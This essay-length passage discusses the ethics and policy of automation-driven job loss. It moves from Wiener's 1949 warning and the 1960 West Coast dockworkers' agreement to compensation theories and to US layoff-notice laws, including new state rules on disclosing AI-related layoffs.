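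Another of Kant's principles, that nobody should treat people merely as a means, may be more helpful. Love, Adamson and colleagues point out in *The Future of Work in the Age of Automation* that the title of Wiener's *The Human Use of Human Beings* echoes it. An engineer who follows this principle has to ask whether anyone has considered the workers' plans and given the workers a say, but she doesn't have to count jobs. Wiener's offer to Reuther met that standard fairly well, since he let the union decide whether to own the machines or suppress them.

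Utilitarianism judges an act by its effects on happiness. As Marshall explains it, a person should consider how many people an act affects, the quality of their happiness and how likely each outcome is. Suppose a machine displaces 100 workers, who lose $40,000 each, and saves 200,000 customers $30 each. Customers save $6 million in total and the workers lose $4 million. But a family that loses $40,000 may lose its home, while few customers will notice $30, so the machine could still reduce happiness overall. If a fund replaced most of the workers' lost pay, the machine would probably increase happiness. On this theory, the engineer's duty depends heavily on what governments and employers do after she finishes her work.

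### Warning the people at risk

Wiener risked very little by sending the letter. He wasn't an employee of the company, and he disclosed his own ideas without saying who had asked for them. An engineer inside a firm has usually promised to keep its plans secret and may lose her job or face a lawsuit if she tells the workers. She could also be wrong and harm the workers who believe her. A 30-year-old car worker who quit in 1949 because he expected an empty factory within two years would have given up many years of rising wages and the company pension that the UAW won at Ford that same year. A responsible warning should therefore make clear how uncertain it is. Wiener did this for Reuther by calling his dates a guess, but he sounded much surer when he compared the future with the depression.

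Wiener's letter was more informative than the news that telephone operators read about dial telephones. It described the equipment and identified an industry and a kind of work, though not a factory or a year. That would not have helped a man on a Detroit assembly line decide when to leave, but a union could use it to negotiate pensions, retraining and severance pay for a million members without knowing which of them would need them. A vague warning can therefore be useful if it reaches an organisation that can spread the risk.

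However, the union's leaders may not do what the workers most at risk would want. An official who expects automation to raise most members' wages has a reason to accept it even if one department will close. Reuther did try to limit the damage. *The CIO Faces Automation* quotes him in support of a programme to stabilise purchasing power "during the transition years". But telling the union was not quite the same as telling the workers, because a worker who never heard about Wiener's letter could not make his own preparations.

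### Changing the machine or who controls it

Wiener's plan for a union-owned manufacturer would have required years of unpaid advice from him and a great deal of money from the union, which would have received only part of the gain. Suppose the union's firm sold a car company a machine for $100,000 and made $20,000 profit, and the machine displaced ten men who earned $3,000 a year each. The profit would replace their pay for eight months, but the car company would save $30,000 every year it used the machine. To get most of the savings, the union would have had to own the car factory as well.

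Suppression would have been harder still, because Wiener thought the ideas were "very much in the air". A union could keep a machine out of factories where it had members, but not out of a foreign competitor's factories. Portside's *Why trade unions should fund automation* (2018) revives the more promising half of his proposal and argues that unions should help steer automation. They would have the most influence before the machine is built, when changing its design is still cheap.

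An individual engineer can sometimes influence the design without owning anything. Other writers on engineering ethics, whose work Marshall reviews, recommend technology that complements human abilities instead of replacing them. The map-checking program, for example, could mark doubtful junctions and leave the clerk to decide about them. She would keep her skill and some of her standing. But if the program lets each checker do twice as much work and the company needs no more maps than before, it needs only twenty checkers instead of forty. The engineer can make it easier for an employer to keep people, but the employer still decides whether to keep them.

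### Professional codes and the case for leaving it to society

The codes of the two largest professional bodies in the field give engineers some support for these duties but do not forbid displacement. Members of the IEEE, the main association of electrical and electronics engineers, promise under its 2020 code to "hold paramount the safety, health, and welfare of the public". They also promise to disclose dangers to the public promptly and to improve people's understanding of the social implications of new technology, which comes close to a duty to warn. The code mentions employment only in a promise not to injure other people's jobs by "false or malicious actions", which an engineer can keep while honestly building a machine that replaces a thousand people.

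The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), which represents computing professionals, adopted its present code of ethics in 2018. Under the code, members should avoid causing harm, defined as negative consequences, "especially when those consequences are significant and unjust". If they cause harm unintentionally, they should undo or reduce it as far as possible. When the interests of different groups conflict, they should give more attention to the less advantaged. A displaced clerk could reasonably appeal to these principles, but a software firm could reply that her loss was not unjust, and the code would not settle the argument. Members must also respect confidentiality, with exceptions that include evidence of a breach of the code. Whether an engineer may tell workers about a secret plan to replace them thus depends on the same unsettled question of whether their loss would be unjust.

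*Engineering and Social Dynamics*, from a volume published by the US National Academies, presents the contrary view. Engineers should recognise technological unemployment as a major challenge but insist that they need not meet it alone, because it is "largely a social problem". As with pollution in the 1970s, government may have to step in, this time to provide for displaced workers. On this view, industry cannot be responsible for the social consequences of decisions it makes to survive in the market.

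The argument about engineers has a lot of merit. Someone who designs a robot arm cannot set unemployment benefits, and if only the most conscientious engineers refuse to work on automation, others will do it instead. But people who share a duty must each still do their part. An engineer often knows earlier than a minister what a machine will be able to do, so she can easily do her part by telling the minister. The comparison with pollution also weakens the claim about industry, because governments dealt with pollution largely by making factories responsible for their own smoke, even when cleaning it up made it harder for them to compete.

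### Warnings from AI companies

Leaders of AI companies have recently issued warnings much like Wiener's while continuing to build the technology. In May 2025 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, told Axios that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level white-collar jobs and raise unemployment to 10–20% within one to five years. He said that producers of AI had "a duty and an obligation to be honest about what is coming". In July 2025 Sam Altman of OpenAI told a Federal Reserve conference that some kinds of job, such as customer support, would be "totally, totally gone". Amodei repeated his warning in his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*. The next month Mustafa Suleyman, head of Microsoft's AI division, told the Financial Times that AI would fully automate most tasks of lawyers, accountants and others who work at a computer within 12 to 18 months.

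These statements reach many more people than a letter to one union, and Altman even named an occupation. But the speakers profit from AI, and a prediction that a product will soon do an accountant's work also advertises the product. Listeners have some reason to discount such a prediction even if it is sincere. Wiener's warning was easier to believe because he had given up money by refusing the job.

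A warning to everyone is most useful to governments. A finance ministry that takes Amodei's warning seriously can expand unemployment insurance without knowing which clerks will need it. Amodei has suggested paying for help with a tax of perhaps 3% on AI companies' revenue from use of their models. The warning adds little to what a clerk can learn from news about chatbots, because she still doesn't know whether or when she will lose her job.

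An AI company can fairly say that it often does not know either. It sells a general-purpose model to thousands of businesses, and it cannot warn a map checker if it has never heard of her employer. A public warning may be the most it can do for her. But if its own staff spend six months adapting the model to check maps for a company that plans to dismiss forty people, it should warn those workers directly, even if it has already warned the public.

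The developer may not be the right one to decide that. The map company might be planning to offer the checkers other work, and it has the more direct duty to tell them, since it will decide who goes and when. But the developer could make it a condition of sale that the customer informs its staff before testing begins, though some customers would then buy from a less demanding competitor. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei describes a gentler form of influence, steering business customers towards doing more with the same number of people instead of the same work with fewer. That might save some of the forty jobs, but the checkers who lost theirs would still need to know the date.

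## West Coast dockworkers in 1960: paying workers for the arrival of machines

Wiener had suggested that a union might own the machines that replaced its members. The International Longshoremen's and Warehousemen's Union (ILWU), led by Harry Bridges, represented dockworkers on the American Pacific coast. It had gone on strike repeatedly since the 1930s to win rules about how its members loaded and unloaded ships. Many of these rules made employers hire more men than the work needed. In October 1960, eleven years after Wiener's letter, the union gave up most of its rules and let employers bring in machines in return for $29 million and a ban on layoffs caused by automation.

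### What the employers bought

Under the old rules, a crane could lift no more than 2,100 pounds of many kinds of cargo at a time. Dockworkers had to unload pallets on the dock and load them again before the cargo went aboard. Each hold had a crew of eight, who often worked in two shifts of four. Carlsson's *Mechanization on the Waterfront* describes the resting four as drinking coffee and playing cards.

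The Pacific Maritime Association's *Memorandum of Agreement on Mechanization and Modernization* (1960) let employers lift larger loads wherever the method of work had changed, move pallets straight from lorry to ship, and put only four men in the hold if machines did the lifting. They no longer had to hire "unnecessary men". They still could not impose a "speed up", which the agreement defined as an onerous workload for an individual, so higher output from machines or smaller gangs did not count as one.

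In exchange, the employers added $5 million a year for five and a half years to the $1.5 million they had already set aside. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Wage Chronology Pacific Longshore Industry, 1934-65* (1966) explains how the fund worked. If new methods cut the average working time in a port below 140 hours in four weeks, the fund would make up some of the lost pay, but not if hours fell because trade was poor. A man who reached 65 with 25 years' service received $7,920, or could retire at 62 with $220 a month for three years. At the basic wage of $2.82 an hour, $7,920 was about 80 weeks' pay for a 35-hour week. The fund also paid disability and death benefits.

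Carlsson estimates that the agreement saved the industry about $200 million by 1966, but gives no source. A rough calculation from the yearly hours and tonnages in Keesling (1979), *An Analysis of the West Coast Longshoring Productivity Trends*, gives a lower figure of about $130 million. This is how much more employers would have spent on labour by the middle of 1966 if each hour of work had moved only as much cargo as in 1960. The fund was worth between 15% and 22% of the savings, depending on which estimate is used. The men also received wage rises, some of which they might have won anyway, and the employers had to buy the machines.

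The wage guarantee was almost unnecessary at first. Trade grew, partly because of the Vietnam War, and dockworkers' total hours rose from 23.8 million in 1960 to 26.7 million in 1966. The fund had $13 million left when the contract ended, and the union shared it out at $1,200 a man. The next contract raised the retirement payment to $13,000 and dropped the guarantee. As containers took over, hours fell from 24.3 million in 1969 to 12 million in 1977, although the ports handled more cargo. The union got a new guarantee only after a strike that closed the ports for 134 days in 1971 and 1972.

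### Who was left out

The fund's benefits went only to men who were already fully registered, known as A men, although employers raised the money from cargo that B men and casual workers also moved. B men were partly registered and took the jobs that A men had turned down, while casual workers were hired by the day. According to *B Men and Automation* (Weir, 1967), B men paid union dues but could not vote, and in San Francisco they had to sit in a separate part of the balcony at union meetings.

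Weir also reports that accidents rose by 20% in the first year of the agreement, while they fell slightly on the East Coast. One year's figures are not enough to prove that the new methods caused the rise. But B men did most of the work deep in the holds, so they would have faced much of any extra danger.

In 1963 the union and the employers removed 82 B men from the San Francisco waterfront. Weir, who was one of them, writes that the hearings were secret, that nobody told the men the charges, and that more than 80% of them were Black. The historian Lim concludes that they lost their jobs without just cause, and describes a seventeen-year legal fight against the union and the employers. According to the bureau's *Wage Chronology Pacific Longshore Workers, August 1969-July 1975*, the 1972 settlement finally gave B men a pay guarantee of 18 hours a week, compared with 36 for A men.

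### Possible and actual compensation

Suppose a machine gains $10 million for its owners and customers and costs displaced workers $4 million. The result for each group depends on how much the winners pay the losers:

| Payment to the workers | Owners and customers | Workers |
|---|---|---|
| nothing | +$10 million | −$4 million |
| $4 million | +$6 million | 0 |
| $5 million | +$5 million | +$1 million |

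Economists often call a change like this efficient even if the winners pay nothing. Under a test that Nicholas Kaldor and John Hicks proposed in 1939, the winners only have to gain enough that they could compensate the losers and still be better off. The test is useful for rejecting bad projects. If the gain from the machine were only $3 million, no payment could leave everyone better off. But a change can pass the test even if a worker who has lost $40,000 receives nothing.

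A common defence is that if a society adopts every machine that passes the test, someone who loses from one will gain from many others. This is plausible for small losses. But suppose the $10 million goes to 200,000 customers, who gain $50 each, and 100 workers lose $40,000 each. One of these workers would have to gain $50 from each of 800 similar machines to make up for that loss.

Even when the winners pay the right total, the money can go to the wrong people. If half of the hundred workers lose $10,000 each and the other half lose $70,000 each, their losses still add up to $4 million. Paying everyone $40,000 would leave each worker in the first half $30,000 better off and each worker in the second half $30,000 worse off. On the docks, the fund paid A men for changes that also affected B men.

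### Whether payment removes the wrong

Payment can prevent a wrong when it is part of a bargain, but it may only repair the harm when it comes afterwards. If a neighbour takes your car without asking and leaves its full value in cash, he has wronged you, even though you end up with the same amount of money as if you had agreed to sell it to him.

The A men's position was close to that of a willing seller. Their union could have refused the terms and gone on strike, and the members voted on them. According to Carlsson, more than a third voted against. Those men did not individually consent, but they had a say and received the same benefits as the other A men. The B men had no vote and received no money from the fund. If the employers owed the B men anything for the change, paying the A men did not settle that debt.

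The car example assumes that you own the car. Keesling writes that the employers were buying out the longshoremen's "property rights", which made sense because the men's contract guaranteed their working rules. The map clerk had no such rules to sell. She is more like the innocent bystander whom someone shoots in the leg to save a million lives. The company may be right to buy the software and still owe her compensation. If it pays her properly and treats her decently, she may have no complaint left. If it pays her nothing, it wrongs her by failing to pay, even though the purchase was justified. But if her manager had lied to her in March by saying that her job was safe, she could take the cheque and still reasonably expect an apology.

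The writer Eric Hoffer, who worked on the San Francisco docks, objected that his generation had "no right to give away, or sell for money" the conditions it had inherited. The agreement protected every A man's job but let many of the jobs disappear as the men retired, so part of the loss fell on future dockworkers. Hoffer was right that they had no say. But if a union could never trade away inherited conditions, it could not exchange an outdated rule for a pension. The objection seems strongest when the present members keep all the money, as they did with the $1,200 bonuses.

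### Private schemes and the size of the loss

The dockworkers' agreement was unusually generous, but there were other schemes like it. In *An Economic Critique of Current Technological Change Displacement Techniques*, Ross (1971) assessed the arrangements that Canadian employers and unions had made for workers displaced by new technology. Ross judged them by whether the people who lost the most got the most help, and concluded that any success was largely due to "luck and circumstance".

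Severance pay depended on length of service in 88% of the agreements that provided it, and on income in 96%. Suppose a firm pays one week's wages for every year of service. An electrician who has earned $200 a week for twenty years receives $4,000 and might find another job the next day. A young labourer who has earned $100 a week for two years receives $200 and might be out of work for six months. Ross accepted that age could be a good guide to loss in physical jobs. Evidence from the American telephone operators and the Dutch workers suggests that it is often a good guide elsewhere too, since older people in both groups lost more. But a scheme based on seniority gives very little to the young labourer, even if he is out of work for months.

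Other schemes moved the loss to someone else. A Vancouver publisher protected about seventy permanent workers by hiring only temporary staff before new equipment arrived. The permanent workers it displaced then took over the temporary jobs. Ross wondered what had happened to the temporary workers. Seniority rules protected older workers at the expense of younger ones, and compulsory early retirement did the reverse.

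Voluntary early retirement was harder to fault, because people accept it only if the offer seems worth more to them than staying. Most of the dockworkers' retirement payments were for voluntary retirement, but the agreement also allowed the union and employers to force some men to retire at 62, with an extra $100 a month until they turned 65. Retraining was weakest where workers needed it most, because a firm has little reason to train people well for jobs elsewhere and often chooses trainees who are already well educated. If the firm closes, most of its promises lapse.

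Ross wanted payments to match actual losses, which a joint committee of managers and workers could assess. This would be fairer than a flat rule, but it could discourage people from looking for work. If a fund makes up every dollar of lost pay, a worker gains nothing by taking a job at $150 a week instead of one at $100. A fund could avoid this by replacing, say, 70% of lost pay, though the worker would then bear the rest.

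### The insurance people would choose

Ross measured schemes by the losses they covered. Parr (2022), in *Automation, unemployment, and insurance*, asks what protection people would have bought if they had been able to insure themselves fairly. He uses an imaginary insurance market, an idea that comes from the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin. Everyone in this market has the same amount to spend, understands the policies and can buy them on the same terms. People know the average risk of displacement, but not their own. Parr argues that justice requires giving people at least the opportunities they would have had with such insurance. No government can work out what each citizen would have bought, so it would have to rely on preferences that most people share.

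In the example of the machine that gains $10 million and costs $4 million, suppose that the 100 workers who will lose their jobs are among the 200,000 customers, and nobody knows who they are. Replacing their lost pay would cost each customer $20, and retraining them at $10,000 each would add $5. Stopping the machine would protect everyone's job, but each customer would lose the $50 gain. Most people would probably choose the $25 policy. Stopping the machine would cost each customer $25 more, and with a one-in-2,000 chance of losing their job, that is worth paying only for someone who values keeping the same trade at more than $50,000 (2,000 × $25), beyond the pay and retraining.

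Parr thinks most people would want more than unemployment benefits because they also value using a difficult skill, spending time with colleagues and having their work recognised. They would therefore choose retraining and economic policies that create jobs. In a separate paper on automation and taxation, Parr argues that society can embrace automation so long as it creates new job opportunities for people whose livelihoods automation destroys.

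Money can therefore replace only part of a trade. It can help a dockworker of 63 with a bad back a great deal, and he may prefer $220 a month to another winter in the hold. But a map checker of 45 may need another job in which her judgement matters, and even that job would not replace her fifteen years of knowledge about British road junctions. Parr accepts that new work may be only a good second-best.

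One difficulty is that nobody actually consents to imaginary insurance. The clerk never chose the $25 policy. Parr can reply that the clerk never had a fair chance to choose one, which is why the government should provide it. But it is also hard to predict what people would choose, since few know how well retraining works. The dockworkers' choice in 1966 shows how much information matters. They gave up their wage guarantee in a contract that offered larger retirement payments, a few years before their hours halved. Parr's imaginary buyers have nearly perfect information, so they would have known not to give up the guarantee.

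### Agreement between left and right

Parr also explains why Rawls's rule about the worst-off group gives little practical guidance here. Rawls counted both income and positions of responsibility as advantages, but his theory gives no exact weights for them. A government choosing between higher unemployment benefits and more retraining would need those weights.

*Technological Displacement and the Duty to Increase Living Standards* (Nye, 2020) argues more generally that both followers of Rawls and followers of Robert Nozick, a libertarian philosopher who defended strong property rights and a minimal state, should support political action to counteract displacement. Followers of Rawls should support it because many of the people displacement has hurt are among the worst off. This argument is compatible with Persad's objection to special compensation, since Nye wants to raise disadvantaged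 workers' living standards generally.

The case from Nozick is harder to make. Nozick thought that people are entitled to whatever they acquire fairly or receive through voluntary exchange, but that past violations call for compensation. Nye points out that much of today's property can be traced to force or fraud, and that many poor workers might not be poor if their ancestors had kept their land or freedom. Governments also paid for much AI research with taxes. A strict libertarian regards taxes for anything beyond a minimal state as theft, so on that view the workers who helped pay for the research should get something back. Awkwardly, this argument would give a displaced lawyer a larger claim than a displaced cleaner, because the lawyer has probably paid more tax.

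Nye's other argument relies on a rule that Nozick took from John Locke, that people may take unowned things only if this does not make others worse off in certain ways. Nye imagines five shipwrecked people swimming towards an island. The first to arrive claims all of it and lets the others ashore only if they become his slaves. Hardly anyone would think he has a right to do this. Nye concludes that people whose wealth goes back to such a first claim must help others escape destitution when they can easily do so.

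Nozick would probably have resisted applying this limit to automation. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), he said that it does not cover a seller who loses business because someone else starts selling the same thing, and the clerk is in much the same position as that seller. But Nye's version applies only when people face destitution, so it could support a basic safety net even if Nozick was right about competition. Nye's version would not justify a $7,920 payment to a dockworker who already had a pension.

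### Taxing or limiting the machines

Some people would rather slow automation than pay for its effects. They could do this with a robot tax, which is a tax on machines or software that replace workers. Bill Gates, a co-founder of Microsoft, suggested in 2017 that governments should tax a robot that does a $50,000 job about as much as they taxed the worker it replaced.

One reason for such a tax is that work is good for people because it gives their lives structure and purpose. Parr thinks a liberal state should not rely on this belief. Someone who would rather look after her grandchildren may reasonably think paid work is overrated, and the state should not use its power to favour other people's idea of a good life. The insurance argument avoids this problem because it relies on what people would choose to protect. Parr also doubts that many people would choose robot taxes, which would mean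 giving up cheaper products and easier jobs, unless automation became far faster than it was in early 2022.

This does not rule out every robot tax. A government may need the money, or it may want to stop favouring machines through the tax system. Suppose a worker earns $50,000 and her employer pays another $3,825 in payroll tax. Software that does the same job for $52,000 costs more than her wages, but her employer saves $1,825 by using it. A tax on the software could remove this incentive, but so could a lower payroll tax, which would not require the government to define which software counts as a robot.

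In 1972 the West Coast union and employers agreed to a similar arrangement, in which employers paid $1 a ton on containerised cargo that outside workers packed or unpacked near a port, to support the pay guarantee. A federal judge ruled the charge illegal within months. It was also partly a tax on other people's labour, since many of the outside workers belonged to a rival union, the Teamsters.

Dockworkers on the East and Gulf coasts have chosen to limit the machines. After a three-day strike in October 2024, members of the International Longshoremen's Association approved a six-year contract in February 2025. It raises basic wages by about 62% and bans equipment that works without human involvement. Employers can introduce partly automated equipment only if the union agrees to the staffing. West Coast employers have had the right to automate terminals since 2008, in return for better benefits,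 according to the Pacific Maritime Association's *PMA-ILWU Contract*. The association also says that paid hours grew more than twice as fast at automated terminals as at others between 2015 and 2021. Some of this work may have moved from one terminal to another.

The eastern contract gives union members the protection that Parr's imaginary buyers would probably reject as too expensive. But the members know their own jobs are at risk, and customers elsewhere pay much of the cost through higher shipping prices. Air Freight News (2023) credits the 1960 agreement with helping West Coast ports profit from containers while resistance held back eastern ports. Growing trade with Asia would have favoured the West Coast anyway.

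### Who should pay

The dock employers paid the workers. They had chosen the new methods and gained from them, and the union was strong enough to insist on payment. Making an employer pay also forces it to consider workers' losses before it decides whether to automate. Suppose software would save a company $1 million but cost its staff $1.5 million because many would spend months out of work. If the company had to cover the whole loss, it would keep the staff. But a company that expects to pay a lot whenever it lets people go may hire fewer people in the first place.

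An employer can also avoid paying compensation without doing anything dishonest. A new map company that starts with software and no checkers has nobody to compensate. It may take so much business from the clerk's company that her employer goes bankrupt and cannot pay her.

A tax on developers could make the software firm that supplied the new company contribute. Amodei's proposed tax of 3% on revenue would raise money without anyone tracing each lost job to a particular program. But it would also apply to software that helps doctors find tumours and displaces nobody, and developers would pass some of the cost on to their customers. General taxation spreads the cost more widely. Most taxpayers gain a little from cheaper products, so asking them to contribute does not imply that they did anything wrong.

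An employer should pay for broken promises and for the losses that its own decision causes for people who have spent years learning its particular work. Taxes are a better way to fund retraining and a minimum income, because anyone may need them and some people have no employer who could pay. A casual dockworker in San Francisco, for example, might have worked for a different company every day of the week.

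## Layoff notice laws, 1988 to 2026: what a specific warning requires

The West Coast dockworkers knew about the new machines in advance because their union had negotiated over them. Most American workers have no union, so an employer can plan to replace them without their knowledge. Since 1989 federal law has required large employers to give some warning before they dismiss many people at once, whatever the reason. In 2025 and 2026 three states also required employers to report whether AI or other automation was involved.

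### The WARN Act

The U.S. Congress' *Worker Adjustment and Retraining Notification Act* (1988), usually called the WARN Act, applies to businesses with at least 100 employees, not counting part-timers. They must give 60 days' written notice before they

- close a site, or a unit within it, if at least 50 people there lose their jobs within 30 days
- lay off at least 50 people at one site within 30 days, if these make up a third of the staff
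- lay off at least 500 people at one site within 30 days.

The employer must notify the workers' union or, if they have none, each worker. It must also notify the state agency that helps dislocated workers and the head of the local government. Dismissing people in small batches does not avoid this requirement, because batches within 90 days count together unless they have separate causes.

An employer that breaks the rule owes each worker up to 60 days' pay and benefits. It can also face a penalty of up to $500 a day for failing to notify the local government, unless it pays the workers within three weeks. A court cannot stop the layoff, so in practice a company can dismiss people without notice if it is willing to give them two months' pay.

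Employers can give less notice after a natural disaster. A company seeking money to stay open can also keep quiet about a closure if it reasonably believes that the news would scare off lenders. The broadest exception covers business circumstances that the employer could not reasonably have foreseen. These generally have a cause outside the employer's control, such as a major customer suddenly canceling a contract, according to the Labor Department's rules for the Act in eCFR's *Worker Adjustment and Retraining Notification* (1989). A company that replaces its staff with software would find this exception hard to use because it chose the software. Appeals courts disagree about whether a company that relies on the exception after giving too little notice owes the full 60 days' pay, according to OpenJurist's *29 U.S.C. § 2102*.

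The rules also require that "all notice must be specific". Employers must tell workers without a union the date they will lose their jobs, or a two-week period that includes it, and whether the loss is permanent. A standard warning on every payslip does not count, and neither does a notice that an employer gives routinely, whether or not a layoff is coming, to evade the law. This is close to the distinction between generic awareness and a specific warning. A chief executive's yearly statement to staff that AI will change all their jobs does not count as notice.

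The WARN Act would not help the clerk even if her company were American. Closing a whole department of map checkers could trigger the law, since the department would count as a unit, but it would need at least fifty checkers, and forty would not be enough. Congress added that employers below the thresholds should give notice where possible, but set no penalty for failing to do so.

### What the states have added

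The federal rules do not require employers to tell workers why they are losing their jobs, though the reason would help workers decide where to look next. If a map company closes a clerk's department because it has lost customers, she can apply for the same job at a rival. If software can now do the work, the rival may be about to buy it too, and she might do better to look for a different kind of job.

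New York was the first state to ask about automation in layoff notices. Its notice law was already stricter than the federal one. Employers must give 90 days' notice, and the law covers a layoff of 25 full-time workers if they are a third of the site's staff, according to Gutstein and Uddin (2025) in *New York Amends WARN Act to Require Disclosure of AI-Related Layoffs*. In January 2025 Governor Kathy Hochul announced that the state would add a question about AI to collect data on how the technology affects workers, Clark and Foreman report in *Governor Hochul Seeks to Expand New York WARN Notice Requirements*. Since March 2025 the state's form has had a checkbox for "technological innovation or automation", and an employer that ticks it must specify whether the technology was AI or something else, according to TheWrap's *New York Becomes First State to Require Employers Disclose*.

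New York's legislature has since passed a broader bill that would require businesses with more than 50 employees to report every year on how AI affects their hiring and business practices (Post-Journal, *Legislature passes AI reporting requirement*, 2026). In August 2026, its sponsors were still urging Hochul to sign it (New York State Senate, *Hinchey, Bronson, Labor Coalition Call for Signing of AI Labor Information Act*, 2026).

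Connecticut's Public Act 26-15 took effect in October 2026. Giella (2026) reports in *These states require companies to admit AI is taking your job* that employers in the state must address in their WARN notices whether job cuts are connected to AI or other technological change. They must also tell job applicants when they use AI in hiring.

California's Senate Bill 951, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 30 September 2026, asks for much more detail. GovBuddy's *SB 951* (2026) reproduces the statute. It applies when AI or other automated technology causes a layoff "in whole or in substantial part" by replacing or automating jobs. The employer must put the sentence "This notice is for a technology displacement" at the top of the notice and then give

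- the number, occupation and location of the layoffs that are substantially due to the technology
- the job functions that it will take over
- the type of AI system or other technology.

Both workers and the state receive this information. California's employment department must publish summaries of the notices, with statewide totals every quarter. The statute does not set its own starting date, but Giella reports that it takes effect in July 2027.

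The bill leaves the thresholds, 60-day notice period and penalties in California's existing law unchanged, according to Littler's *California Amends its WARN Act (Again)* (2026). The mass-layoff rule still applies only when an establishment with at least 75 employees lays off at least 50 of them within 30 days. The requirement to tell workers whether the employer will arrange job-search help comes from an earlier law, in force since January 2026, according to the California Employment Development Department's *Amendments to the California Worker Adjustment and Retraining Notification Act* (2026).

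CalMatters' *SB 951* (2026) shows that earlier drafts of the bill went further. One would have required 90 days' notice when technology displaced 25 workers or a quarter of the workforce, whichever was less. At companies with more than 100 workers, displaced staff would have had the first chance to bid for other jobs. Employers would also have had to tell the state when they stopped hiring for a job because of AI. On that last point, the final law only requires the employment department to study the issue and report by 2028. The clerk and her colleagues would have qualified for notice under the 25-worker draft, but forty people are too few under the law Newsom signed.

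The California Chamber of Commerce opposed even the final bill because of compliance costs and possible penalties, according to Xinhua's *California governor signs laws to protect workers from AI risks* (2026). Adding a few lines to a notice that the employer must send anyway seems to cost little. Deciding what "substantial part" means is harder. Suppose a company loses a fifth of its customers, buys software that does half of the remaining work, and dismisses sixty people. Its managers could honestly disagree about how many of the sixty the software displaced.

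Congress has not passed any comparable law. Senators Mark Warner and Josh Hawley introduced the AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act in 2025, and members of the House introduced a version in June 2026. Neither had become law by early December. Under the bill, employers, including federal agencies, would have to tell the Department of Labor how many people they had laid off because of AI, and the department would publish the results. The reports would help the government plan but would not give workers earlier warning.

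### What companies announce and what they file

Challenger, Gray & Christmas, a firm that helps dismissed workers find jobs, tracks the job cuts that American employers announce and the reasons they give. Giella reports that employers attributed 142,393 cuts to AI from January to November 2026, 21% of the total, up from 54,694 in the same months of 2025. Yet more than 160 companies filed layoff notices in New York in roughly the first year of the checkbox, and National Law Review reports that none attributed the cuts to AI or automation. HR Grapevine's *WARN filings* (2026) reports that these companies included Amazon, Goldman Sachs and Morgan Stanley, although all three had discussed adopting AI tools.

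The comparison is a little unfair because the larger number covers the whole country and mostly a later period. The 2025 figure of 54,694 cuts is a better match. New York has about one in sixteen American jobs, so its share would be about 3,400. Some of these cuts would have been in layoffs too small to require a notice, but zero is still surprisingly low.

One explanation is that companies hide AI's role from the state. Briefly's *No Company Has Admitted to Replacing Workers With AI in New York* points out that many companies have celebrated handing repetitive work to AI, but admitting to replacing people with it could damage their reputation. An employer has little to gain by ticking the box. Michael Goldfarb, an employment lawyer whom Giella interviewed, said "a checkbox is only going to be a checkbox" without clear guidance on what counts.

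The opposite explanation is that companies exaggerate AI's role to investors. A chief executive who hired too many people in 2022 would probably rather announce an AI strategy than admit the mistake. Human Resources Director's *AI blamed for 112,713 job cuts* (2026) reported in October that labour data did not support employers' frequent claims about AI. Raymond and Dillon found that GitHub Copilot reduced hiring but did not increase departures, which also fits this explanation, though their data end in June 2025.

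Both explanations could be partly true. Some companies may also have been honest both times, because an announcement can describe a plan for the next several years, while a notice covers specific people who will leave on a specific date. Procter & Gamble recently said it would cut its supply-chain staff by 20–30% by 2030 through automation, according to CFi.CN's *11月AI裁员暴增16倍 非科技企业重组潮来临* (2026), a Chinese financial news report. CME Group (2026) warns that Challenger's report does not separate planned near-term layoffs from later ones.

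The monthly figures are also uneven. Blumenfeld (2026), in *Challenger Report*, counted 75,321 job cuts in November. Employers attributed 20,992 of them to AI, more than 16 times the number in October. May and November together made up 42% of the year's AI total, so much of that total probably came from a few large announcements.

California's law could help show which explanation is right. A company that is exaggerating will struggle to list the job functions its software has taken over. If a company is hiding something, it will have to leave those functions out of a document that can be read by the dismissed workers, who know what they used to do. But the law adds no new penalty for omitting these details.

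### Whether notice helps

The best evidence that notice helps workers comes from Sweden, where many white-collar agreements give workers an extra six months' notice if they are over 55 and have ten years' service. *Mandatory notice and layoff, job search, and efficiency* (Cederlöf, Fredriksson and colleagues, 2024) uses this rule to study white-collar workers aged 52 to 58 whose employers notified them of a layoff between 2005 and 2016. Workers just over 55 are otherwise much like those just under it, so any sudden difference between the two groups is likely to come from the rule.

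Younger workers received 6.7 months' notice, and workers just over the age limit received about 2.6 months more. The increase was smaller than six months partly because some workers had less than ten years' service and some employers paid workers to leave early. Older workers stayed with their old employer 1.3 months longer and spent almost that much less time without a job, so they did not start new jobs any later, even though they could have waited longer. Their new jobs also paid about 3% more. Workers with shorter notice took a 9.3% pay cut when they moved, compared with 6.1% for those with longer notice.

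The workers with longer notice gained the equivalent of 1.6 months' pay over about two years. About 59% of this came from less time out of work, 27% from larger severance payments and 14% from higher wages. The wage advantage was gone after two years, as workers who had accepted worse jobs moved to better ones.

Cederlöf and colleagues also compared notice with money. Younger workers tended to receive more severance when many of the colleagues laid off with them were over 55, presumably because unions negotiated for the whole group. This let the researchers estimate the two effects separately:

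| What the worker receives | Time out of work | Pay in the next job |
|---|---|---|
| one more month of notice | 0.6 months less | 1.7% higher |
| 30,000 kronor more severance (about a month's pay) | 1.5 months more | no clear change |

The reason seems to be that people search more effectively while they still have a job. For the same amount of searching, employed workers found new jobs at a rate 12% to 29% higher than unemployed workers. This is a serious problem for a law like the WARN Act, which lets employers replace 60 days' notice with 60 days' pay. The clerk may get the same amount of money either way, but without notice she has to tell interviewers on Wednesday morning that she is unemployed.

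The Swedish result may not apply to every worker. The people in the study were older, mostly had well-paid office jobs and already had more than six months' notice, so the study does not directly measure the difference between two months' notice and none. Earlier American research on the WARN Act usually compared workers at firms the law covered with workers at other firms, a weaker method because the firms may differ in other ways. The older American telephone operators are also a reason for caution, because they suffered hardship even though the cutovers were public news.

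### Why workers are owed notice

Notice would still matter morally even if it had no effect on average earnings. The clerk expects to be at the map company next year and makes other decisions on that basis. Suppose the company signs the software contract in February, and she takes on a larger mortgage in April. If the company had told her in February, she could have stopped counting on the job before she took on the mortgage. By May she can only deal with the consequences. Even if the company had every right to end her job, it had no similar right to let her make plans around a job it had already decided to end.

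Notice protects, at fairly low cost, some of the ability to plan ahead that Allen Buchanan's trainee technicians lost. It also lets an employer withdraw an expectation it created, for example by changing "there will be work for you here" to "there will be work for you here until June".

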